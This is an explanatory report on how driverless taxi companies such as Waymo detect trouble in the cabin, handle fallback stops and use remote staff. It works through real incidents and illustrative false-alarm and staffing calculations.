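An unfastened seat belt is the clearest automatic signal of forbidden conduct. If a Waymo's sensors detect one, the car shows or plays an alert, and support staff may speak to the passengers. Waymo described this process in a January 2026 safety plan submitted to California's transport regulator, the Public Utilities Commission. The plan appears in *Appendix to Complaint* (2026), which the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) filed in a case against Waymo. A weight sensor in the driver's seat could similarly detect a passenger sitting there.

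Cameras can reveal much more, but staff don't watch every ride. They may review video after someone raises an issue, and occasionally watch live "in more urgent circumstances", according to a Waymo support page quoted in Associated Press' *Police detain 2 teens after a joy ride in a Waymo* (2026). Waymo records sound only during support calls or when a passenger turns the microphones on, so staff could usually see a fight but not hear the threats that led to it.

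Waymo passengers can also report trouble themselves by pressing the support button on the screen. The company says it typically answers calls and chats within 60 seconds. Los Angeles's transport department suggested a limit of 180 seconds for a first response, but Waymo opposed any fixed limit. Even 60 seconds is a long wait for someone under attack, but passengers can also call 911 directly through the app.

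It is much less clear how software detects unusual behaviour. Waymo says it uses machine learning to help flag riders who may be breaking its rules. Its safety plan also describes software that detects a phone or wallet left in the cabin and alerts the departing passenger through an outside speaker. Neither statement explains how the company would detect a gun or a medical emergency.

| Problem | What Waymo or the police have described | What remains unknown |
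|---|---|---|
| Unfastened belt | Sensors trigger an alert, and staff may call | How often the sensors are wrong |
| Phone or wallet left behind | Software detects it and alerts the passenger | How reliably it works |
| Tampering with the outside sensors | The car stops or stays stopped, and support staff receive an alert | How often this happens |
| Gun in the cabin | Staff saw an apparent gun on camera | Whether software flagged it first |
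| Birth | Support staff detected "unusual activity" | What drew their attention to the car |

Tom's Hardware's *Waymo robotaxi calls cops on riders handling loaded AR-style ghost gun* suggests that people may review footage after the car's sensors flag something. This is plausible, but the article presents it as the magazine's own understanding of the procedure.

### How a model scores an unusual ride

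One way to find unusual rides is to measure how far each differs from the rides in a model's training data. Suppose a model reduces a minute of cabin video to two numbers, the height of the passenger's head and the amount of movement. Developers calculate the average of each number over thousands of ordinary rides, along with its standard deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies. If a new ride's head height is *a* standard deviations from average and its movement is *b* standard deviations from average, the model can combine them:

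score = √(a² + b²)

Developers then choose a threshold, and the model flags any ride that scores above it. If the two numbers vary independently and each follows a bell curve, 1% of ordinary rides will score above about 3.03. These invented passengers show the result.

| Passenger | a | b | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sits upright and reads | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | No |
| Slumps unconscious | 3.5 | 1.5 | 3.8 | Yes |
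| Hunts for a phone on the floor | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.6 | Yes |
| Sits still with a rifle across the knees | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | No |

The score measures how unusual a ride is, and unusual rides are often harmless. A real model would use hundreds of numbers, many of which it would learn from the images, so it might well react to the rifle, but it might also react to a harmless object such as a cello.

Developers can instead train a model to recognise particular things, such as guns or cigarettes. That should work better for those things, but it misses everything else. If the model sorts images into categories, low confidence in all of them can be another sign of an unfamiliar scene, but an unreliable one, because neural networks can assign high confidence to images unlike any in their training data.

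Some crimes would go undetected by all these methods because nothing in the cabin looks wrong. In June 2026, a burglar stole activewear from a San Francisco yoga studio and left in a Waymo, according to the Associated Press. On camera, he may have looked like any other passenger carrying clothes.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose dangerous conduct occurs once in 10,000 trips, and a detector catches 99% of cases but wrongly flags 1% of normal trips. In a million trips:

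true alarms = 100 × 0.99 = 99

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alarm in 100 is real. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would also miss more real cases.

At Waymo's September volume in California, about 51,000 rides a day, this detector would raise about 515 alarms a day, of which five would be real. Reviewing each alarm for two minutes would take about 17 hours a day, which two or three staff could handle. The detector is therefore accurate enough to flag rides for staff to review, but far too inaccurate to call the police automatically.

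Suppose the reviewers recognise 95% of the real cases and wrongly confirm 1% of the false alarms. In a million trips, they would call the police for 94 real cases and 100 harmless ones, so about half of the calls would be justified. Without reviewers, the detector's false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01% to match this.

The calculation assumes that people and software make unrelated mistakes, but both could mistake a black toy gun for a real one. Reviewers who see 100 harmless rides for each dangerous one may also start to clear alarms without looking carefully.

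The same detector is much more useful for common problems. These figures are also for a million trips.

| How often the conduct occurs | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 trips | 49,500 | 9,500 | 84% |
| 1 in 1,000 trips | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 trips | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 trips | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |

If passengers left a belt unfastened on one trip in 20, the car could sensibly issue a reminder without asking anyone. Most reminders would be correct, and a mistaken one would delay the passenger by a few seconds, whereas a mistaken report of a gun could bring armed police.

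### Gel beads, a rifle and a birth

On 6 July 2026, a Waymo representative told police in San Mateo, California, that two passengers appeared drunk and were firing what looked like a gun from a car window. The representative described seeing a black firearm recoil on camera, according to KTVU's *Teens detained in San Mateo after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns* (2026). About six officers ordered the passengers, two 15-year-old boys, out of the car. Police found an open container of alcohol and a toy gun that fires soft, water-absorbing beads called Orbeez, and handed the boys over to their parents.

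Accounts differ on how the ride ended. The headline *Waymo Robotaxi Drives Law-Breaking Riders Straight To Police* (Hawkins, 2026) suggests that the car delivered the boys to officers, but the article describes it pulling over in a parking lot to wait for police. The police statement quoted in Ars Technica's *Two teens learn the hard way not to do toy gun drive-bys* (2026) supports the article. Officers removed the boys "after calling us and stopping the car". It is unclear whether officers or the car reached the parking lot first. KIRO 7's *Waymo car delivers misbehaving teens to California police* (2026) repeats both versions from other local outlets.

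KIRO 7 also reports that Waymo locked the doors, but Jeanine Luna, the police spokesperson, told the Associated Press that the boys "were not locked in and had every ability to exit the vehicle". Her statement is the better evidence because it came directly from the police, but Waymo did not answer the Associated Press's questions, including how it had learned about the boys. A bystander had photographed them hanging out of the windows, so the first warning could have come from someone in the street.

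The boys may have stayed because a Waymo representative told them the car had mechanical trouble. The Next Web (2026) calls this an apparent ploy to keep them there. Such a ploy was defensible if the representative believed the boys had a gun, because telling them that the police had been called could have provoked them. But passengers who learn that Waymo invents breakdowns may not believe staff who ask them to stay in a car that really has broken down.

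A case two months later involved a real gun. Shortly before 4 a.m. on 3 September, Waymo pulled over a car in San Francisco after detecting a breach of its rules "involving a firearm", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pulls over, calls cops on juvenile riders who had 'ghost gun'* (2026). Police detained a boy and a girl and found a loaded AR-style rifle, along with suspected marijuana and mace. The rifle was a "ghost gun", a homemade firearm that is hard to trace. Tom's Hardware acknowledges that the detail that the rifle was loaded may have come from the police search rather than from Waymo's cameras.

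Waymo's response in both cases broadly followed its safety plan. Under the plan, support staff who see potentially criminal behaviour should end the trip so that the car can pull over somewhere safe, and call 911. The company then considers whether to deactivate the passenger's account. "Potentially criminal" is a broad category that could include a 20-year-old with a beer as well as someone with a rifle.

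Staff have handled some lesser problems themselves. One passenger leaned out of the window of a moving Waymo in San Francisco while her group sang along to music. She says the company stopped the music and called them, according to InsideEVs' *'They Stopped the Music'*. InsideEVs also reports that when five friends squeezed into a Waymo on Halloween, a customer service representative told them the car would not continue until one got out. These are the passengers' own accounts, but the responses seem proportionate.

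An alert also prompted Waymo's response when a passenger gave birth in San Francisco on 8 December 2025. Its support team detected "unusual activity" while she was on her way to the University of California, San Francisco medical centre. Staff called her, learned what was happening and contacted 911 while the car kept going, according to KGO's *Passenger gives birth in Waymo on way to San Francisco hospital* (2025). The Star's *San Francisco woman gives birth in a Waymo self-driving taxi* (2025) reports that Waymo declined to explain how the vehicle detected that something was wrong.

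A rule to stop after any unusual activity would have left the woman in labour at the roadside. She was already heading for a hospital, so continuing was probably the better choice. But a passenger who collapses on the way to work might be better off in a stopped car that an ambulance can reach. Under Waymo's plan, staff call 911 when a passenger needs emergency services, but the plan doesn't prescribe one response for every illness.

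The call also let staff ask the passenger what was wrong. Calling first would work for many other alarms, including those for sleeping passengers, whom support staff already try to wake. It would be much riskier with someone who appears to be holding a gun.

### Reaching for the wheel

In 2025, police in downtown Los Angeles took a man into custody after he allegedly tried to get behind the wheel of a Waymo and drive off, according to the Los Angeles Times. Waymo bars passengers from the driver's seat, but its cars have a steering wheel that someone in the front passenger seat can easily reach.

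Waymo's plan tells passengers not to touch the steering wheel or gear shift, but the automatic stop it describes applies to interference with the car's external sensors. After tampering, staff may end the trip, take action on the account or report the passenger to the police. Designers must separately decide how the driving system should respond to a hand on the wheel. Braking hard whenever someone brushed the wheel would endanger the cars behind, and giving way to the passenger would let anyone take over.

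A passenger who climbs into the driver's seat probably can't drive the car away. Under the plan, specially trained staff can authorise police to switch a car to manual driving, which suggests that the controls are normally disabled. A passenger could still struggle with the wheel or block the pedals. Removing the wheel and pedals would prevent this but make it harder for police or roadside staff to move a stranded car.

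### Children travelling alone

Waymo wants permission to bring its Phoenix teen accounts to California, where passengers under 18 must travel with an adult account holder. Some Californian parents already send their children alone in its cars. A Waymo lawyer acknowledged publicly reported cases of this to an administrative judge, according to Mass Transit's *Parents are letting teens ride in Waymos without an adult*.

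Waymo told the regulator that it was "not feasible" to check every passenger's age reliably. Account holders must confirm they are adults, and the company may suspend those who break the rule. Interior cameras help find violations, but Mass Transit describes them as inexact. In March 2026, SEIU and several of its local branches filed the complaint about unaccompanied minors. They want mandatory age verification, stricter account controls and regular reports, according to the Daily Journal.

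The following month, a support agent asked 35-year-old Nicholas Fleischhauer to verify his age about five minutes into a Waymo ride, according to *Waymo Is Trying to Crack Down on Solo Kids in Driverless Cars*. The check was a nuisance for him and would not have stopped a child willing to lie. Asking for an identity document would be more reliable, but Uber gave the regulator a good argument against that in 2016, citing a 2006 study which found that as many as 11% of American citizens had no government-issued photo identification. People without it were more likely to be elderly, poor or from a minority group.

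Uber also accepted that drivers who discovered that a passenger was a child might reasonably finish the trip and report it afterwards if they were worried about the neighbourhood or the hour. A robotaxi company should usually do the same, because stopping the car to enforce the age rule would leave the child alone on an unfamiliar street. The company can suspend the account once the child has arrived.

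Waymo argues that legal teen accounts would give parents and the company a better view of who is travelling. The unions want California to keep its ban, and Los Angeles's transport department asked for more research first. Teen accounts would probably make rides safer for children whose parents would send them anyway, but if the ban now deters many parents, lifting it would also put more children in cars with no adult to help. Counting the children who now ride alone would help settle this, but Waymo opposes mandatory reporting of passengers' ages because it considers it unreliable and an invasion of privacy.

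### The dispute over watching passengers

The best argument for cabin cameras is that a taxi driver would have seen most of these things too. Without cameras, nobody at the company could have seen inside the car carrying the rifle, and a passenger in trouble might be unable to reach the support button. Footage can also clear a passenger whom the company wrongly accuses of damaging the car. Waymo told the regulator that nobody knows how well a driver deters bad behaviour compared with cameras and quick access to support. It added that drivers can endanger passengers.

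A driverless taxi company can keep a recording of a ride long after a human driver would have forgotten it, and the police can obtain that recording. Waymo had received at least nine search warrants for vehicle footage, according to Motor1's *Woman Gets In A Waymo—Then The Car Starts Interrogating Her*. American law gives passengers limited protection against such requests. As Techdirt's *Waymo Tells Cops* explains, courts often treat information people give a company as voluntarily disclosed, even if they could not have used the service otherwise.

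Waymo says it will challenge, limit or reject police requests for footage that lack a valid legal basis, such as a warrant, according to Gizmodo's *Waymo Says You're Not Getting Its Footage Without a Warrant*. That policy does not prevent Waymo from volunteering information, and the company's privacy terms allow it to share data to protect the safety of passengers and others. In San Mateo, Waymo reported the boys before the police had asked for anything, and officers requested the footage afterwards.

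Companies may also use the recordings for other purposes. Wong, who found the instructions for Waymo's voice assistant, also found an unreleased privacy policy. According to Digital Trends, the policy suggested that Waymo was preparing to use interior camera data to train generative AI and to target advertising. A spokesperson told Andrew J. Hawkins of The Verge that Waymo had "no plans" to use cabin footage to train models for targeted ads. That answer does not rule out using the footage to train models for other purposes.

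Before it closed, Cruise told passengers in *Cameras inside the car for safety and support* that a specialist could see live video during a support call, and that the company recorded sound only during those calls. Limiting live viewing to calls would protect privacy better, but staff could then miss a passenger too ill to answer or too frightened to speak.

A wrong report to the police can do far more harm than an unnecessary age check. In San Mateo, officers made what Luna called a "high-risk traffic stop" on two boys with a toy. In Cleveland in 2014, a police officer shot and killed Tamir Rice, a 12-year-old Black boy who had been playing with a replica gun. The 911 caller had said the gun was probably fake, but the dispatcher did not tell the officers. A robotaxi agent who is unsure about a weapon should say so clearly and ask the dispatcher to tell the officers.

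Unequal treatment can begin before anyone calls the police. If a model is trained on data with few people from a particular group or with a particular disability, it may flag their ordinary movements more often. Reviewers may then interpret the same behaviour differently depending on the passenger, treating it as a threat or a joke. According to Waymo's plan, every contact with rider support creates a record, sorted by type of problem. The company could use those records to publish how many alarms led to a police call and how many of those calls proved mistaken. To find out whether some groups attract more false alarms, it would also need to know which groups passengers belong to, but asking them would create another privacy problem. An outside auditor could instead review a sample of the footage under strict limits and give Waymo only the totals.

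## Stopping safely and bringing in a human

Once a company notices a problem in the cabin, it has to decide whether the ride can continue. A fallback is what a system does when it cannot continue as planned, and it is graceful if it sacrifices service before safety. A taxi company should be willing to delay the passenger, then change the drop-off point, and eventually end the ride before it accepts a greater risk of injury.

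### Six steps from carrying on to calling 911

The table lists the possible responses from mildest to most drastic. Some of the conditions are proposals, because Waymo, Tesla and Zoox do not appear to have published a complete procedure of this kind.

| Step | What should trigger it | What should reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Continue | A problem that does not affect safety | Signs of danger, or a request to stop |
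| 2. Ask the passenger | The software cannot tell what the passenger wants or whether they are well | A clear answer |
| 3. Consult remote staff | Silence, conflicting answers, a call for help, or a road that confuses the driving system | Staff settle the question, and the driving system finds a safe way to proceed |
| 4. Stop at a suitable place | The passenger wants to get out, the trip cannot continue, or nobody at the company answers an important question | The cause has gone, the passengers want to go on, and the doors and belts pass the usual checks |
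| 5. Stop at once | Fire, or a fault that makes it more dangerous to drive on to a better place | A trained person checks the cabin and the road, then authorises the car to move |
| 6. Call emergency services | A threat to life, or a passenger whose condition staff cannot establish | The dispatcher or the crew decides that nobody needs help |

A problem doesn't have to pass through every row. Smoke in the cabin should trigger the last two steps immediately, while an unpaid fare should never go beyond the first. The emergency call can also accompany any other step. When a passenger gave birth in a Waymo, staff contacted 911 while the car continued to the hospital.

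The third step needs a time limit, because remote staff may not answer. Aurora told Senator Markey that if its staff do not respond, its truck will carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway (Interiano's reply gives this as a safety requirement). Waymo's cars are also meant to pull over after a collision, whether or not an agent confirms it. Both designs allow a person to improve the outcome but do not depend on one being available.

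A driverless taxi should need stronger evidence to reverse a safety measure than to trigger it. Otherwise, a smoke sensor that flickered on and off would make the car keep stopping and starting in traffic. A passenger who says "I'm fine" can settle a question about their health, but staff should be more careful if the passenger says this after an emergency stop, because someone else in the car may be threatening them.

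### Where the car comes to rest

A fallback that ends the driving should leave the car in a minimal risk condition, the stable stop that every Level 4 system must be able to reach. "Minimal" is relative, since the best available stop may still be a bad one. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), an industry draft, divides these stops into two categories. In a "park vehicle" stop, the car can still steer, brake and detect hazards well enough to leave the traffic lane and park. In a "stop-in-path", it can only come to a controlled halt in its lane.

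A car may have to stop in its path if an axle breaks or the road is flooded. It may also have to do so in heavy traffic if it has lost its main power supply and its reserve battery would run out before it reached the side of the road. The draft separately covers failures that leave the driving system unable to carry out a fallback, such as an insect swarm disabling several sensors at once. The car should still stop, but engineers call this failure mitigation rather than a minimal risk condition.

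BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, a definition from Britain's national standards body, explains that how a car should stop depends on where it is and what has gone wrong. A car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might move to the hard shoulder, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser sensor) might halt immediately. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) sets minimum requirements and test procedures for the two simplest manoeuvres, a straight stop and a stop within the lane, either of which could leave passengers sitting in traffic.

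The 2019 draft did not settle how long a car should look for a parking place before stopping in its lane, and called for standards bodies to work out the criteria. The delay is often short. At 30 mph, a car reaches a lay-by 300 metres ahead in about 22 seconds, and a passenger who feels sick can probably wait that long. At 65 mph, it takes nearly two minutes to reach an exit two miles away, which is too long if the car is on fire.

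The draft follows J3016 in defining the condition by the risk of a crash. FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, gives the purpose as reducing the risk of "a collision or other loss". The broader wording suits a taxi better, because someone in a stationary car can be hurt by things other than a crash.

### When a stopped car is not safe

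A breakdown stranded Apollo Go passengers in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Police said more than 100 cars had stopped and blamed a system malfunction, according to Courthouse News. A 26-year-old livestreamer called Luka was on an expressway when his car stopped. He reached customer service only after more than a dozen attempts over 30 minutes, and staff asked him to stay in the car, according to Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026). After an hour he called the police, who arranged for someone to drive the car to a place where he could get out, but by then he had been stuck for nearly two hours.

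A man surnamed Lu, possibly the same passenger, told City News Service that trucks were speeding past on both sides. In his video, his calls for help through the car's rear screen repeatedly disconnected. Another passenger's car stopped after turning a corner, and its screen displayed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes. When nobody came, the passenger pressed the SOS button, heard that staff were on their way, and eventually got out without them.

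Police reported no injuries and said that passengers could open the doors, but an officer quoted by GDN Online said some were afraid to step into heavy traffic. Stopping may have been the best Baidu's cars could do after the fault, but passengers on the expressway still needed someone to come and protect them from traffic or move the cars.

People outside can also make a stopped car dangerous. In January 2026, Doug Fulop and two other passengers were riding through San Francisco in a Waymo when a man crossed in front of it, doubled back and began screaming at them. He punched the windows, tried to lift the car, and yelled that he wanted to kill the passengers for giving money to a robot. The car stayed where it was because it stops when a person is nearby, according to Griffith, who reported the attack for The New York Times.

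The passengers called 911 and Waymo's support line. Waymo told them it would not direct the car away while someone was standing close to it, and that they would be OK with the doors locked. The attack lasted about six minutes, until cheering bystanders distracted the man and he moved far enough away for the car to leave. Police arrived shortly afterwards. Their report supported Fulop's account, and a Waymo spokesperson called the incident rare.

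Waymo had a good reason not to order the car forward. A remote agent with an incomplete view could send it into the attacker or a bystander, and people might falsely report an attack to get a car through a crowd. The locked doors also kept the attacker out. In a similar incident in Los Angeles, five men on e-bikes surrounded Anders Sorman-Nilsson's Waymo for about five minutes and demanded that he open up. He told Griffith that he felt safe, and that a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet.

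But Fulop believed the man would have broken a window if he had kept hitting the same one. A fixed rule against moving also lets anyone trap passengers by standing next to their car, and the rule is now public. Fulop stopped using Waymo for a time and said he would avoid it at night unless the company changed the policy.

A narrower rule could protect both the passengers and the people outside. Staff would tell the driving system that someone was attacking the car, and the system would look for a clear path forwards or backwards and leave at walking pace, braking as usual for anyone who stepped in the way. This wouldn't work if people blocked the car both in front and behind. It might have worked on Fulop's ride, since someone punching the side windows is not blocking the road ahead. Waymo designed a similar tool to nudge stopped cars off fast roads, so the obstacle may be its policy as much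 as its technology.

### When the passenger asks for the stop

Passengers can also start a fallback themselves. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's draft *Passenger-Initiated Emergency Stop (PES) Behaviors* (2019) recommends that every commercial driverless taxi have an emergency stop that passengers can always reach, for dangers such as a fire in the cabin, violence between passengers or a collapsing bridge. This stop is much more drastic than Waymo's ordinary pull-over request, which can take several minutes.

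When a passenger presses the emergency button, the car should respond at once, by slowing down or speaking, so that passengers know the button has worked. It should look for an immediately available place to stop outside the traffic and, if there isn't one, make a controlled stop in its lane. The draft suggests it could then switch on its hazard lights, warn the passengers about passing vehicles, and stay put until someone such as the fleet operator authorises it to move.

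A year later, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for Passenger-Initiated Emergency Trip Interruption* recommended that all such vehicles have a "PES" (the emergency stop), a "PEC" (presumably an emergency call) or both. The two suit different dangers. A passenger in a fire needs a stop button, because it works within seconds and doesn't depend on staff. The button would have been useless to Fulop, whose car had already stopped, and harmful to the woman in labour on her way to hospital. A car with both features would serve all of these passengers.

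The 2019 draft distinguishes misuse of the button, when a passenger misunderstands what it does, from abuse, when someone deliberately defeats its safeguards. Either could leave a car standing in fast traffic. The draft suggests warning labels, careful placement and a two-step control, such as a cover that must be lifted before pressing. It also mentions possible penalties like those for pulling the emergency stop on a train.

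Every deterrent also makes the button harder to use in a real emergency. Someone with weak hands may be unable to lift the cover, and someone in a smoke-filled cabin may not read the label. The draft tells developers to consider passengers with disabilities, and it allows other ways to request a stop as long as the main one remains. Spoken requests would be an obvious addition. According to the draft, nobody yet knew which deterrents worked best.

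The 2020 practice acknowledged that the industry had not agreed on how much control passengers should have. Passengers with too little control may feel trapped in a car that isn't responding to a danger they can see, but giving them too much can let one frightened passenger create a hazard for everyone on the road. A sensible compromise is to let passengers make the car stop but let the driving system choose where, with a strict limit on how far it may go first.

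Waymo lets passengers cancel an ordinary stop, but the 2019 draft left open whether they should also be able to cancel an emergency one. The person cancelling could have caused the emergency, so the car should stay put until staff have spoken to everyone in it.

In 2025, Becky Navarro and her companions were riding through Austin when their Waymo stopped. She said that it was on the MoPac Expressway, that other cars were honking at them, and that it would neither move nor let them out. In her video, she argues with a support agent while the screen displays "please exit now" and a voice warns of approaching vehicles. She believed the doors unlocked only because she threatened to broadcast live on TikTok.

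Waymo gave a very different account, saying that the passengers had pressed "pull over" and that the car had stopped at the side of a 30 mph road with a sidewalk. It said they could have left at any time by pulling the handle twice, once to unlock the door and once to open it, and that support staff never unlocked it remotely. IBTimes UK's *Passengers Say They Were Trapped In Driverless Taxi Stopped Mid-Street* reports both versions but does not establish which is right about the road.

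Even if Waymo was right on every point, "user error" is a poor explanation. A passenger who pulls a handle once and finds the door still shut will reasonably conclude that it is locked. The screen could have displayed "pull the handle twice", and the agent could have said it aloud. The passengers also seem to have had no easy way to undo the stop. They kept asking the agent to move the car, while the screen kept showing instructions to get out. A "continue ride" button would have solved the problem for anyone who pressed "pull over" by accident.

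The terms for different kinds of stops have been confusing from the start. The 2019 draft on minimal risk conditions says that a passenger's emergency stop is not one, because nothing has gone wrong with the driving, but its summary lists that case as valid. In December 2025, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Information Report on Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicle (ADS-DV) Stopped Conditions* offered a taxonomy of stopped conditions and defined the main terms, to help people inside and outside the industry discuss them consistently.

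Agreed terms would make incident reports easier to compare. They would be most useful to passengers if companies also recorded why the car stopped, whether the people inside could safely get out, and who could start it again. Fulop's car and Luka's were both stationary with passengers inside, but Fulop's couldn't move until an attacker stepped back, while Luka's needed a person to drive it.

### What a remote helper needs

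Koopman sets four conditions for safe remote help. He was writing about traffic, but they apply just as well to passengers.

The car has to recognise when it needs help. Koopman calls this a huge technical challenge, because learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. Mike Johns, an AI consultant, was taking a Waymo to the airport in Phoenix when it began circling a car park. It made eight circles, and the problem took five to seven minutes to solve, according to Lake (2025), in *A Waymo passenger filmed his self-driving cab losing control*. The incident suggests a second difficulty, because each circle may have looked like good driving, and the failure was obvious only to someone who noticed that the car was getting no closer to the airport.

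The service software could also detect this and alert a support agent if a car had been moving for two minutes without getting any closer to its destination along the route. Detours and one-way streets would cause some false alarms, but an agent could dismiss them in seconds. A support agent did call Johns, though it is unclear whether the car or someone else had alerted the company.

Koopman's second condition is that the helper understands the situation, which may mean reviewing what happened before the request. His example is a pedestrian on the ground, who may have tripped or been hit by the car. In a cabin, an agent who joins after a fight may see only two silent people. Motional's remote assistants cannot see the cabin, so rider support would have to describe it to them. Johns's agent could say only that the car might have a "routing issue", and he found her answers so evasive that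 he suspected she was a machine.

The helper also needs enough time and control to solve the problem, and this is where the Phoenix ride failed most clearly. The agent told Johns that she had no option to control the car, said she was "trying to pull it over", and directed him to the app. Johns correctly objected that the problem was "between you and the car, not my phone". An agent talking to a passenger in a malfunctioning car does not need to steer it, but should be able to order it to stop at the next safe place. On Fulop's ride, Waymo's staff had six minutes and were on the phone throughout, but company policy kept them from moving the car.

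Remote staff make mistakes, and the car may be unable to catch them. Koopman points out that if a car cannot tell whether a light is red and asks a person, it has no way to check the answer. In a similar case, the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

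Waymo's driving system can reject an unsafe path that an agent suggests, but no software checks what an agent tells a frightened passenger to do. Telling Luka to stay in the car was defensible because traffic was passing at speed, but the same instruction could be fatal if the car were on fire. Companies should give support staff a short script for each kind of stop, and staff should always start by asking what the passenger can see outside.

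### What Waymo told Senator Markey

Waymo told Markey in a reply dated 17 February 2026 that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any time, about half of them in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. An Event Response Team based entirely in the United States handles the more complex jobs, such as responding to collisions and dealing with police and riders. The 70 do not appear to include ordinary rider support staff, so the figure gives little indication of how quickly a passenger who presses the support button will reach someone.

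Waymo declined in its letter to give the ratio of agents to cars. A fleet of 3,000 works out to roughly 43 cars per agent, but not all of the cars are on the road at once, so in practice there are fewer cars per agent.

The same figures put a limit on how much help each ride can receive. Seventy agents working around the clock provide 705,600 minutes a week. Waymo provides at least 400,000 rides a week, so:

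705,600 / 400,000 ≈ 1.8 minutes of agent time per ride

The real average must be below 1.8 minutes per ride, because agents also wait for requests and deal with empty cars. How often they help cannot be calculated from this limit. If a request takes 15 seconds, an agent could answer seven per ride in that time, but the true number could be far below one. Waymo said its driving system resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers, but it did not disclose the total.

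Markey's office was also concerned about transmission delays. Waymo reported a median delay of 150 milliseconds each way between its cars and American agents, and 250 milliseconds for agents abroad. Research cited by the office suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but no study or federal standard has set a limit for giving a car advice remotely. For a passenger in a stationary car, such delays hardly matter compared with a wait like the San Francisco dispatcher's 53 minutes on hold.

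In a press release, Senator Edward J. Markey's office promised legislation on where remote staff work, their qualifications, transmission delays and reporting. Requiring reports on how long passengers and emergency crews wait for an answer would help people in stranded cars more than limiting transmission delays.

Waymo says in the letter that remote assistance agents do not continuously monitor cars, but its help page for interrupted rides says "We monitor all of our active cars". These statements seem hard to reconcile, though they could both be true if software or another team does the monitoring. On the help page, Waymo also promises that if a car cannot continue, roadside staff will arrive within a few minutes and drive the passenger to the destination, and it tells passengers to stay belted until then. That is good advice if help arrives that quickly, but much less so if hundreds of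 cars stop together and passengers have to wait longer.

### Three hundred requests on New Year's Eve

Suppose that the bars in a city close on New Year's Eve and 300 robotaxi passengers need help at the same moment. Some cannot find their car, some have fallen asleep and a few are in danger. Each request takes three minutes, and the company has 15 staff on duty. These numbers are invented. The time needed to clear the queue is:

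(300 × 3) / 15 = 60 minutes

The staff answer 15 requests immediately and another 15 every three minutes after that. The last passengers wait 57 minutes, and the average wait is 28.5 minutes.

| Arrangement | Queue clears in | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 staff, first come, first served | 60 minutes | 28.5 minutes | 57 minutes |
| 30 staff | 30 minutes | 13.5 minutes | 27 minutes |
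| 15 staff, with software handling half the requests | 30 minutes | 13.5 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 15 staff who take the 30 most urgent first | 60 minutes | 1.5 minutes if urgent, 31.5 if not | 3 minutes if urgent, 57 if not |

Sorting by urgency makes the other 270 passengers wait an average of three minutes longer. Without sorting, about 24 of the 30 urgent requests would wait more than ten minutes if they were scattered randomly through the queue.

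Urgent requests are hard to identify. An unconscious passenger may be the quietest of the 300, so the company cannot rely on who presses the button most often. It can use other evidence, such as whether the car is in a traffic lane, whether anyone has pressed an emergency button, and whether the passenger answers a recorded question. It should also tell passengers where they are in the queue, so that they have less reason to call again. Luka called more than a dozen times, and if all 300 passengers did the same, the calls could swamp the system.

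An hour is also the best case, because it assumes that no new requests arrive. Fifteen staff who take three minutes per request can answer five a minute, so if five new ones arrived every minute, the queue would never shrink.

New Year's Eve is predictable, so a company can schedule extra staff. Zoox monitors how busy its remote guidance staff are and will call in more people, move work to another centre or reduce the number of cars available. Offering fewer cars puts safety before service, but it doesn't help anyone who is already riding, and some people who can't get a car might drive home drunk.

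Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains why some of the company's cars got stuck when nearly a third of San Francisco lost power on 20 December 2025. The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the "concentrated spike" in requests caused a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

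The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reported that over 1,500 Waymos stalled, but it appears to have counted stops rather than cars. Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages, and the company told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so some must have stopped more than once. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve the car manually, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

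The number of stoppages alone does not explain the backlog. If each had led to one three-minute request, the total would have been about 80 hours of work. Seven or eight agents could have handled that if it had been spread evenly over 11 hours. The requests must have come in bunches, taken much longer than three minutes, or greatly outnumbered the stoppages. A company that plans its staffing from daily averages would be unprepared for any of these.

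Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. But Waymo's main fix does involve software. The company is giving cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions with fewer questions (third row of the table). It has also introduced a system for ranking problems by priority (fourth row).

Neither change deals with cars that block one another. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. Waymo's agents answer one car's request and then return to the general pool, so they may never see that the car behind it has to move first. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption but would not say how many remote staff it has for each car, or when it would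 be able to answer faster.

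## How developers test for unexpected passengers

San Francisco's power cut exposed the weakness of Waymo's confirmation requests in real traffic. Developers prefer to find such problems at a desk, where mistakes do little harm, and then test the remaining cases in simulation, with volunteers and finally with customers. Desk methods can cover thousands of cases, but only tests with customers fully show how customers behave.

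### Guide words for a taxi ride

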